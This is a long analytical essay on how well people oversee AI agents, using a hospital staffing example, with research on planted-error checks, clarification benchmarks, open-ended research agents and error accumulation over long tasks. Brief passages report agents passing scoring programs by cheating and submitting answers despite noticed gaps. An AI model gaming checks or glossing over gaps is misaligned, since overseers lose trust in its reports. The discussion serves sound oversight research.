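The hospital could plant errors by occasionally showing the nurse a rota with a deliberate fault, which the software would withdraw if she approved it. Ten such tests would be quite informative, because a nurse who catches only half of all faults has about a 1% chance of catching nine or more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's planted-error experiment shows that the method can measure how well people check, but not that people check better when they know that planted errors exist. Bainbridge warned against artificially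 increasing a computer's failures, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling the nurse about the tests might reduce this problem, but she may then spend her time trying to spot the tests.

She could write down which nurses she would move before seeing the agent's proposal. This prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later comparison. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users tend to dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The method also takes time. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and then had to check the computer as well. A hospital would probably have to reserve this method for a few serious decisions.

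With batch review, the agent finishes a coherent piece of work and presents all the changes together. It must hold the changes back, or work on a copy, until the review is over. If it asks separately to move one nurse at noon and another at half past twelve, each request may look harmless, but a charge nurse who sees both could notice that resuscitation will be short-staffed at one o'clock. In Anthropic's usage data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This suggests that users look harder at a proposal when it is about what to do next, but it isn't a test of batch review, since people may reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one.

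Rotation means moving reviewers to other tasks before their attention fades. The half-hour limit on vigilance supports it. But if a new reviewer needs 15 to 30 minutes to understand the situation, as Bainbridge's operators did, each half-hour of watching takes 45 to 60 minutes of staff time. And even if fatigue caused the whole fall in detection from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures, the hospital could expect fresh reviewers to miss 83% of dangerous commands.

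Rotation may do more to preserve skill if reviewers spend some of their time doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The charge nurse could write one rota a week without the agent. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in their normal work.

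These methods will achieve little if an employer rewards only speed. The company He and colleagues studied measured success by how many changes its engineers completed, so it recorded the gain in output but not the loss of review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

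### Poor checking and the need for checks

Human checking may still be necessary even if people do it badly. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 testers approved a dangerous command, but their approval did not make it safe. Human checking would be unnecessary only if serious faults were rare enough to tolerate or something else caught them. The steady reversal rate in the study by He and colleagues is a little evidence for this, but only for one company's software in the short term.

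Evidence of poor checking does count against having a person briefly check every change. Suppose the charge nurse spends a minute on each of 1,000 changes a month and catches dangerous ones at the same rate as Anthropic's testers. If ten of the changes are dangerous, she will stop one or two in almost 17 hours of work. Stopping a fatal error would justify those hours, but she might do better by spending the same time on the 50 riskiest changes, at 20 minutes each. The hospital would then need a reliable way to identify those 50 and would have to accept that nobody will read the other 950.

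Routine approval also makes poor use of people's strengths. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists in human error tend to treat variation in people's behaviour as a fault to control, although few of their own remedies would work without it. Bainbridge similarly observed that companies train operators to follow instructions, then rely on their intelligence because written procedures cannot cover every situation. A nurse who responds to a motorway crash by ignoring the planned rota may be the department's most valuable safeguard, even if she would miss a staffing error on a quiet day.

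Some failures happen too fast for any reviewer to catch. Bainbridge wrote that such processes need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given agent is possible. If neither a person nor an automatic check can oversee the hospital's agent well enough, it should not be changing rotas, and adding a nurse to click "approve" would not make it safe.

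## Whether current systems can structure open-ended problems

People who are bad at catching a machine's mistakes may still be needed to decide what it should work on. A charge nurse who misses a faulty rota may also be the only person who knows that patients kept in for observation should not count as "waiting". If language models can solve the problems they are given but cannot formulate them, people will have to formulate them, however good the models become at solving them. The theoretical arguments about transformers do not settle whether models can formulate problems, but researchers have begun to test it.

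Researchers can test the parts of structuring separately. A solver has to notice that something is missing from the problem, ask for it, choose a formulation, and abandon that formulation if it fails. For example, an agent told to "reduce waiting times" might notice that nobody had defined waiting, ask the head of the department, choose to measure the time from arrival to first treatment, and change the measure after finding that staff often recorded treatment times hours late.

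### Noticing that something is missing

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) defines the simplest case exactly. A problem consists of variables, the values each can take, constraints that link the variables, the values already known, and a target variable to solve for. The problem is underspecified if the known values and the constraints do not determine the target. For example, nine nurses are on shift, two must stay in resuscitation, and the other seven work in either triage or the fast lane. The number in the fast lane could be anything from zero to seven until someone says how many triage needs. If triage needs three, the fast lane gets four.

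This definition assumes the target is already set, so it covers a manager who forgot to mention a number but not one who hasn't decided what to measure. Most tests of whether models ask for clarification also involve forgotten or unclear details, so they are fairly easy tests of whether a model can structure a problem.

Models still do badly on open-ended problems. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks that leading models can usually solve, and had people put three to five gaps in each. About 42% of the gaps were missing facts, such as how short a stop had to be in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that named schools in the south. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which supplied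 a missing detail only when asked about one of the gaps.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts and the percentage of gaps it asked about.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Gaps asked about | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
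| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |

The scoring made the models look worse at asking than they were, because an agent could pass only by filling every gap. If a task has four gaps and a model has a 62% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in only 15% of attempts. With three independent attempts, it has a 38% chance of doing so at least once, which happens to be Claude's score on the database tasks. Elfeki and colleagues also chose gaps that an agent could not fill by searching or guessing, whereas in ordinary work some guesses would be right.

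The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked questions and worked confidently from false assumptions. Claude often acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A hospital could not fix this by making Claude better at noticing gaps, because Claude had already noticed them.

Elfeki and colleagues also checked when the gaps became visible. Claude asked about 63% of the gaps in a database task when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task. This fits Simon's claim that requirements emerge during the work, and it means someone has to be available to answer questions after the agent has started.

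### Asking for it

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, examined agents' decisions to ask questions separately from their ability to use the answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 500 real bug reports as short summaries without most of the technical detail, such as code and error messages. They gave agents either the full report or the summary, and let them question a simulated user who had the full report.

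The agents seldom asked without encouragement. When told only that it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries. When told that asking was critical to success, it failed to ask about 18% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily about only 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder, which solved similar numbers of programming problems, never asked under any of the instructions. When strongly encouraged to ask, Llama 3.1 70B asked about more than 90% of both the summaries and the full reports, so its questions did not indicate whether anything was missing.

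In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the models to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then solved 89% as many problems as it did with full reports. Two weaker Claude models reached up to 80% of their full-report results, while DeepSeek-V2 and Llama reached 59% and 54%. The better models could therefore use the answers well when they were required to ask.

Claude Sonnet 4 also asked about four questions per problem, compared with Qwen's six, and got nearly as much information. It did this by reading the code first and asking only about what it could not find there. This is valuable where people's attention is scarce. But the simulated user, unlike a charge nurse in the middle of a shift, was always available and willing to help.

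These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have a similar weakness in web research. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes DiscoBench, a test by researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University. They wrote 211 research questions containing 463 ambiguous points, such as a description that fitted several people. The best of eleven recent models answered 43.1% correctly. Removing the ambiguities raised accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points.

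Warning the models to look out for ambiguity helped them detect it. Their average score on a combined measure of missed ambiguities and false alarms rose from 45 to 65 out of 100, but the share of questions they answered correctly rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Repeated searching was a poor substitute for asking the user. Models succeeded at 93.4% of the ambiguous points when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed immediately, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. These figures do not prove that extra searching does harm, because models may search longest at the hardest points.

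The models were best at detecting factual errors, because the search results contradicted them. They were much worse at detecting unclear criteria, where several standards are reasonable and the evidence conflicts with none of them. The hospital's instruction has this fault. The hospital's records are equally compatible with reducing the mean wait and reducing the number of patients who wait over four hours, so an agent could read all of them without finding any sign that it had chosen the wrong measure.

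Training can make models better at asking questions. Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model, giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its programming, and training on programming improved its database work. This is good evidence that the weakness is at least partly temporary, although people had to write the list of gaps.

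Elfeki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there will always be a human in the loop, because some knowledge exists only in people's heads. This is a reason to consult people, such as the charge nurse who knows when the X-ray room closes, but not to make them approve the result. If the agent decides when to consult the nurse, it will ask her only about the gaps it notices.

### Choosing a formulation

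Once the solver has the facts, it still has to turn them into a definite problem. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that an AI system asked whether a treatment reduces deaths may instead build a model that predicts who will die, and report the weight this model gives to the treatment. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to senior doctors, such a model could correctly associate seeing a senior doctor with a higher risk of death. A manager who mistook this association for an effect might conclude that senior doctors were causing deaths. The paper uses the example to argue for the role of statisticians and does not measure how often AI systems make this mistake.

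Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation*, measured something close to structuring open-ended problems. They collected 1,013 situations from five statistics textbooks and a library of data-science cases. For each situation, the model had to decide which of 85 types of statistical problem it called for, which variables mattered and what role each should play. The best scores among 14 models were 72% for the type of problem and 63.2 out of 100 for choosing the variables, measured by overlap with the correct set. No model was consistently best at both, and more elaborate prompts helped little.

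A model that picks the right one of 85 types 72% of the time has some ability to formulate problems. But in a hospital, being wrong more than a quarter of the time would be unacceptable without a check. The test also has an answer key, so a model succeeds by recovering the formulation that a textbook author had in mind. This is closer to a mapping task than to deciding what a hospital ought to measure.

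A study of mathematical modelling contests seems to contradict the claim more directly. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We?*, used 97 problems from a Chinese contest for postgraduates. Each describes a realistic situation over several pages, such as tracking moving targets from imperfect radar readings, and entrants have to build, solve and test a mathematical model of it. Liu and colleagues scored the models' reports separately for seven stages:

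| Stages | Typical score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Identifying the problem; formulating it | Near expert level |
| Developing assumptions; constructing the model; solving it | About 4–6 |
| Writing the code; analysing the results | About 2–3 |

The models' scores fell from the first stage to the last, though they should have risen if models were good at solving problems and bad at formulating them. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen models of different sizes and found that larger ones did better at the early stages but hardly better at the later ones.

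However, scores in the first two stages depended mostly on restating the objectives and organising the information in the problem statement. Much of the structuring had already been done. For each problem, a model proposed a list of subtasks, experts corrected it, and every model then worked through the same list. Choosing assumptions is also part of structuring, since it means deciding what to leave out, and the models scored only moderately on it. They often stated plausible assumptions without checking them, and rarely went back to fix an early weakness.

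The low scores for code are weak evidence about current agents, because the study used models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 that newer ones have overtaken. A more lasting finding is that a report can easily look better than it is. A general scoring scheme from earlier research gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, but its scores barely agreed with those given by experienced contestants (0.012, where 1 is perfect agreement). Criteria written for each problem raised the agreement to 0.673. A hospital manager who reads an agent's polished plan without problem-specific criteria would have much the same difficulty judging its quality.

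Li and colleagues found that successful reasoning begins by identifying a problem's relevant features, but that models most often began by deriving a solution. Models did this in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on problems that called for a diagnosis and a remedy. Models also checked their work much less on ill-structured problems than on other problems, while people checked theirs about equally on both. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves from training on problems with verifiable answers.

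They then wrote general instructions based on the successful traces. For a dilemma, for example, they told the model to identify the conflicting positions, list ways to resolve the conflict, and trace the consequences of each. This improved the strongest group of models by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas, but weaker models did worse overall with such instructions. All the models tested were openly available and had at most 70 billion parameters.

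The stronger models could apparently structure problems to some extent, but did not do so without instructions. A software company could supply those instructions once, so the result only weakly supports having a person frame every job. The gain on dilemmas is also hard to interpret, because dilemmas have no answer key. A model graded each response using another model's answer as its reference, so the instructions may partly have led the models to write the kind of response that the grader scored highly.

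### Abandoning a formulation that fails

Short tests cannot show whether an agent will give up an approach after days of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a longer test they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

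They considered the alternative, anonymous peer review, too unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer could also submit many machine-written papers and publicise only the acceptances.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike the data it is meant for, as when a hospital builds a model on winter patients and uses it in summer. Each paper's research team wrote the question without hinting at a promising approach. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional computing for experiments, and access to the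 web.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). Both scored higher for originality (3 and 2 out of 4) than for quality (2 and 1).

The agents had started well. The reviewers thought their first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the human researchers' own early ideas. The agents also repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The trouble began when the first hypotheses did badly in early tests. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures:

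1. Poor judgement about what good research requires. The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then treated the negative results as substantial findings.
2. Uncreative responses to criticism. When automated reviewers objected to the design of an experiment, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning it.
3. Ineffective backtracking. One agent tried and rejected six approaches to detecting unfamiliar data within fourteen hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never fundamentally changed direction.
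4. Poor awareness of resources. Both agents left more than half of their credits unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
5. Drifting from instructions. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and only one agent used the paid review that each had been given.

After rejecting its six approaches, the agent in the third example argued that no detector of the intended type could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had replaced the question with one that its failed experiments seemed to answer. A hospital agent might similarly try two fast lanes for an afternoon each and report that fast lanes cannot shorten waits. It could honestly report what it did and still lead the manager to drop a good idea. Indeed, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat, and the agents readily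 gave up attractive claims that their data did not support.

The agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed the most serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. An experienced colleague could have helped a great deal by pointing out which objection was fatal.

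Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found a real dataset to test its ideas on, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. But its experiments were again too weak, and it made no novel contribution. So the problem was probably not specific to Claude or its agent software.

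Two research questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Even so, one extra point out of six would not have brought either paper close to acceptance. Some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they acknowledge. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had no answer, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions.

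The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing, and a capable researcher from outside their teams might also have failed in six days. The results show that the agents could not do this research alone, but not how they compare with a person under the same conditions.

Agents have done much better when someone gave them a measure of success. In Anthropic's April experiment on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, the agents could judge each idea by how much of the performance gap it closed. In August 2026, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making models behave as intended, were likewise told which failures to mitigate. In the shadow evaluations, people supplied the question, but the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models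 differed, but it suggests that the lack of a measure of success was a larger obstacle than the technical difficulty of AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Their published results cover older models that these have surpassed, and the strongest evidence against a lasting limit comes from the newer models.

### Finding a goal and choosing one

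ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the solver in unfamiliar, game-like environments with no stated goal. The solver has to act, observe what changes and work out the goal. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

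On the day it published Astra's 62.7%, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for the same model. The scores differed because the foundation used two harnesses, the programs that tell a model what is happening in the test and carry out its moves. The 62.7% came from the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike and so gives the fairer comparison with other models. The other harness let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing context, which control what information stays in the model's view as the history grows.

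A hospital that bought Astra together with OpenAI's software might care more about the 99.9%. The gap between the scores also suggests that Astra often failed on the standard harness because it lost track of what it had learned, not because it could not infer a goal. This may be relevant to the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues partly blame the agents' drift from their instructions on how the software condensed a long history. Better context management might keep an agent within a page limit, but it would less obviously help the agent recognise a weak experiment.

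These scores show that a model can pursue a goal that no one has stated. If Astra's ability carries over to office work, an agent might infer from old rotas, budgets and complaints that the emergency department has always protected its resuscitation room, even though nobody wrote this down.

However, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 chose each goal in advance, so a solver can be right or wrong about it and can keep experimenting until it finds out. The emergency department may have no such goal to discover. If its managers have never considered whether seriously ill patients should wait an hour longer so that more people can wait less, searching the records will not reveal their decision. This is the kind of problem that Rittel and Webber called wicked, so somebody would still have to make the choice.

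A hospital agent also could not experiment as freely as a player in a game, so it would have to ask more questions. But the models tested on HiL-Bench often failed to ask even when a colleague was available to answer.

The hospital could make up for some of this by requiring the agent to write a short statement before changing any rota. The statement would give the measure the agent chose, the alternatives it rejected, who would be worse off, and what result would make it change its approach. The statement for Plan A would show the head of the department, in a minute or two, that seriously ill patients would wait six hours instead of five, and the head could reject the plan before anyone wrote a rota.

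## Whether errors accumulate over many steps

Suppose the head of the department accepts the agent's statement and tells it to start. The agent may then take a hundred steps, such as querying the records, counting the nurses, drafting a rota and comparing it with people's leave. Even if the goal is right and each step is easy, a mistake at any step could spoil the rota.

### The multiplication argument

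The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the best-known source of the worry that errors accumulate over many steps. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called models that write one token after another "doomed". If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

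If each of an agent's n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that these figures also give reason for optimism, though people usually quote them as a reason for pessimism. If a system completes each step correctly with probability p, its chance of completing the job falls to s after about ln s / ln p steps. For s = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in single-step accuracy therefore lets the system do a job ten times as long with the same chance of success.

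### What a checkpoint buys

If a checker reviews each step and repairs nine in ten errors, the error rate falls from 1% a step to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from about 37% to about 90%. The arithmetic is the same whether the checker is a person, a program or a second model.

The gain depends entirely on the share of errors that the check catches. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the check caught the same share of errors, the chance of success would rise from 37% to just 42%.

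A reviewer doesn't have to check every step. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step gets through ten steps without an error 90% of the time. If a reviewer checks each batch of ten steps, spots nine out of ten faulty batches and has them redone correctly, about 99% of batches end up right. A hundred-step job then succeeds 91% of the time, with only ten reviews.

In theory, one review at the end would do even better, because catching and repairing nine out of ten faulty jobs gives a success rate of 94%. But a reviewer will probably find it harder to spot one slip among a hundred steps than among ten, and there is more work to redo. Some steps also have effects that nobody can undo, such as leaving the resuscitation room short of a nurse for an hour, so the best places for a checkpoint are just before those steps.

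### Errors that agents repair and errors that spread

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself.

The result is very different if a system can recover from its errors. A 2026 article on a Stanford website, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, compares the formula with a model in which a system can go off track and come back. Suppose the hospital's agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance of noticing and recovering at each step. Its chance of being on track levels off at 0.20 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 95%. Under LeCun's assumptions, it would almost certainly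 have failed by step 1,000. The agent can recover only from mistakes it can notice and reverse.

Independence can also fail in the other direction, when one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But Qwen3-32B, the best open model they tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting 15 turns in a row right when it had to answer without written reasoning.

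Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models did worse as the researchers inserted more errors, and making the models larger did not help. This is apparently because models learn to continue text plausibly, so they follow a history full of errors with more errors.

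If a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, a checkpoint helps more than multiplying the success rates of the steps would indicate, because correcting a mistake also removes it from the text the model reads next.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. They were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards models for completing the task rather than for continuing the text plausibly, and the software deletes the model's earlier reasoning before each new turn.

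Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have replaced all three. The researchers say that success on their task is necessary for long real-world jobs but not sufficient, since real agents choose among many possible actions. Their experiment shows that the error rate depends on how developers train and run a model, and they say it is not inherent in transformers.

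### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called MAKER on a much longer task. The task is the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which Shojaee's team had seen reasoning models' accuracy collapse. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that got an average of one move in 1,000 wrong would have practically no chance of finishing.

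MAKER works like this:

1. It makes a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the prompt for the following move.
3. MAKER asks for each move several times, until one answer has three more votes than any other.
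4. It throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was wrong far more often when it rambled.

Voting is powerful because it shrinks the error rate so quickly. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 99%, the error rate per step is one in 100 with a lead of one, about one in a million with a lead of three, and about one in 100 million with a lead of four. The chance of solving the whole puzzle perfectly would then be 34% with a lead of three and 99% with a lead of four. GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate, so a lead of three was enough. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains affordable for very long tasks.

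The formula again assumes independent errors. In the experiment, the first two votes for a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers made these shared errors rarer. However, if a model usually gives the same wrong answer, more votes make the system more likely to choose it.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents didn't have to work one out. Each step has only one correct move, which makes matching votes easy to count. The next agent can also work from the position of the disks without reading a long history. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan, and they leave what they call "insight" for later work. In a preliminary experiment with promising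 results, agents also split the task into parts themselves, but that task was multiplying large numbers, which also has a known answer.

The hospital's agent could use voting to turn an agreed staffing rule into shifts. It could not use voting to decide how to measure waiting, because every copy of the model might choose the mean wait and so ignore the patients who wait longest. MAKER shows that errors need not build up over a long job. Nobody approved any of its million steps, but people had structured the problem before it began.

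### How METR measures long jobs

Real work rarely divides into a million identical moves. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, measures how well agents do on longer, more varied tasks by comparing them with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
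2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR also counts only work that is hard to split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task.

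METR estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. By these estimates, the tasks it can complete 80% of the time are less than a fifth as long as those it can complete half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a similar gap for earlier models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

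### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for such gaps. He suggested that an agent runs a constant risk of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour job would then have only a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one, since it would have to get through two eight-hour stretches in a row. Its half-life would be eight hours, because its chance of success would halve with every eight hours added to the job.

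If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success at length t is 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives

t = h · log₂(1/p).

With h = 16 hours, the formula gives about 5 hours at 80% success and about 14 minutes at 99%. But METR's estimate for Mythos at 80% is only 3 hours 6 minutes, and the formula predicts 87% success at that length. Reliability therefore falls faster than it would at a constant failure rate. Because 16 hours is a minimum, the discrepancy may be larger.

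Ord later withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post, relies on a reanalysis of METR's data using a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is

exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the scale and k sets how the risk changes during a task: it stays constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, agents do worse than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

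The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. METR uses a third type, called log-logistic. The table shows what each type implies for Mythos. The second and third curves pass through both of METR's estimates if we take the 50% horizon to be exactly 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 5 hours 9 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 3 hours 6 minutes | 4 minutes |
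| Weibull | 3 hours 6 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that much useful work requires that level of reliability. If the table's figures are taken literally, a hospital that wanted 99% reliability between checks would need one after every 2 to 14 minutes' worth of human work. A job that would take a person eight hours would need about 34 to 230 checks, far more than a charge nurse could do properly.

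### Whether risk changes during a job

METR's curve cannot establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a job, which would help on long jobs. The average failure rate can fall over time even if the risk in each job stays the same. If half of all jobs are hard, and an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard job and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one, 27.5% of attempts fail in the first hour. Most of the surviving attempts are on easy jobs, so only about 20.5% of them fail in the second hour. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

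In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves like METR's are compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Zhao then looked for further evidence in METR's repeated runs. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour job should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour job of the same kind, since both involve two hours of exposure. If the risk rises during a job, two successes at the short job are more likely than one at the long job.

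Zhao found no clear evidence that risk falls for any of the models. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, the results suggested that it rises. The results were less clear in the newer dataset, where three of five leading models showed the same pattern in runs from different batches, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The analysis also assumes things that the data cannot verify, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Zhao notes that even if the result is right, it could mean either that mistakes compound or that longer tasks are harder for agents than human completion times suggest. To tell which, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

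METR's repeated runs also show that an agent's failures often depend on the task rather than on chance. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each step had an independent chance of failure, and the tasks were equally hard, most tasks would have mixed results. Running the agent again, or letting several copies vote, might help with the mixed third, but the tasks it always fails require a person, a better model or a different tool.

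### How far the horizons apply to real work

The time horizons are rough estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its task set as nearly saturated, meaning that too few tasks were long enough to challenge the best models. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Results also depend on how METR scores cheating. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so human reviewers examine suspicious runs and change the scores if necessary. If an agent solves five of ten long tasks and passes two more by cheating, its success rate is 50% or 70%, depending on whether the reviewers count those two. With so few long tasks, a few of these decisions can move the horizon by hours.

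The human timings add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. A 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours, but the trend over time would barely change. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

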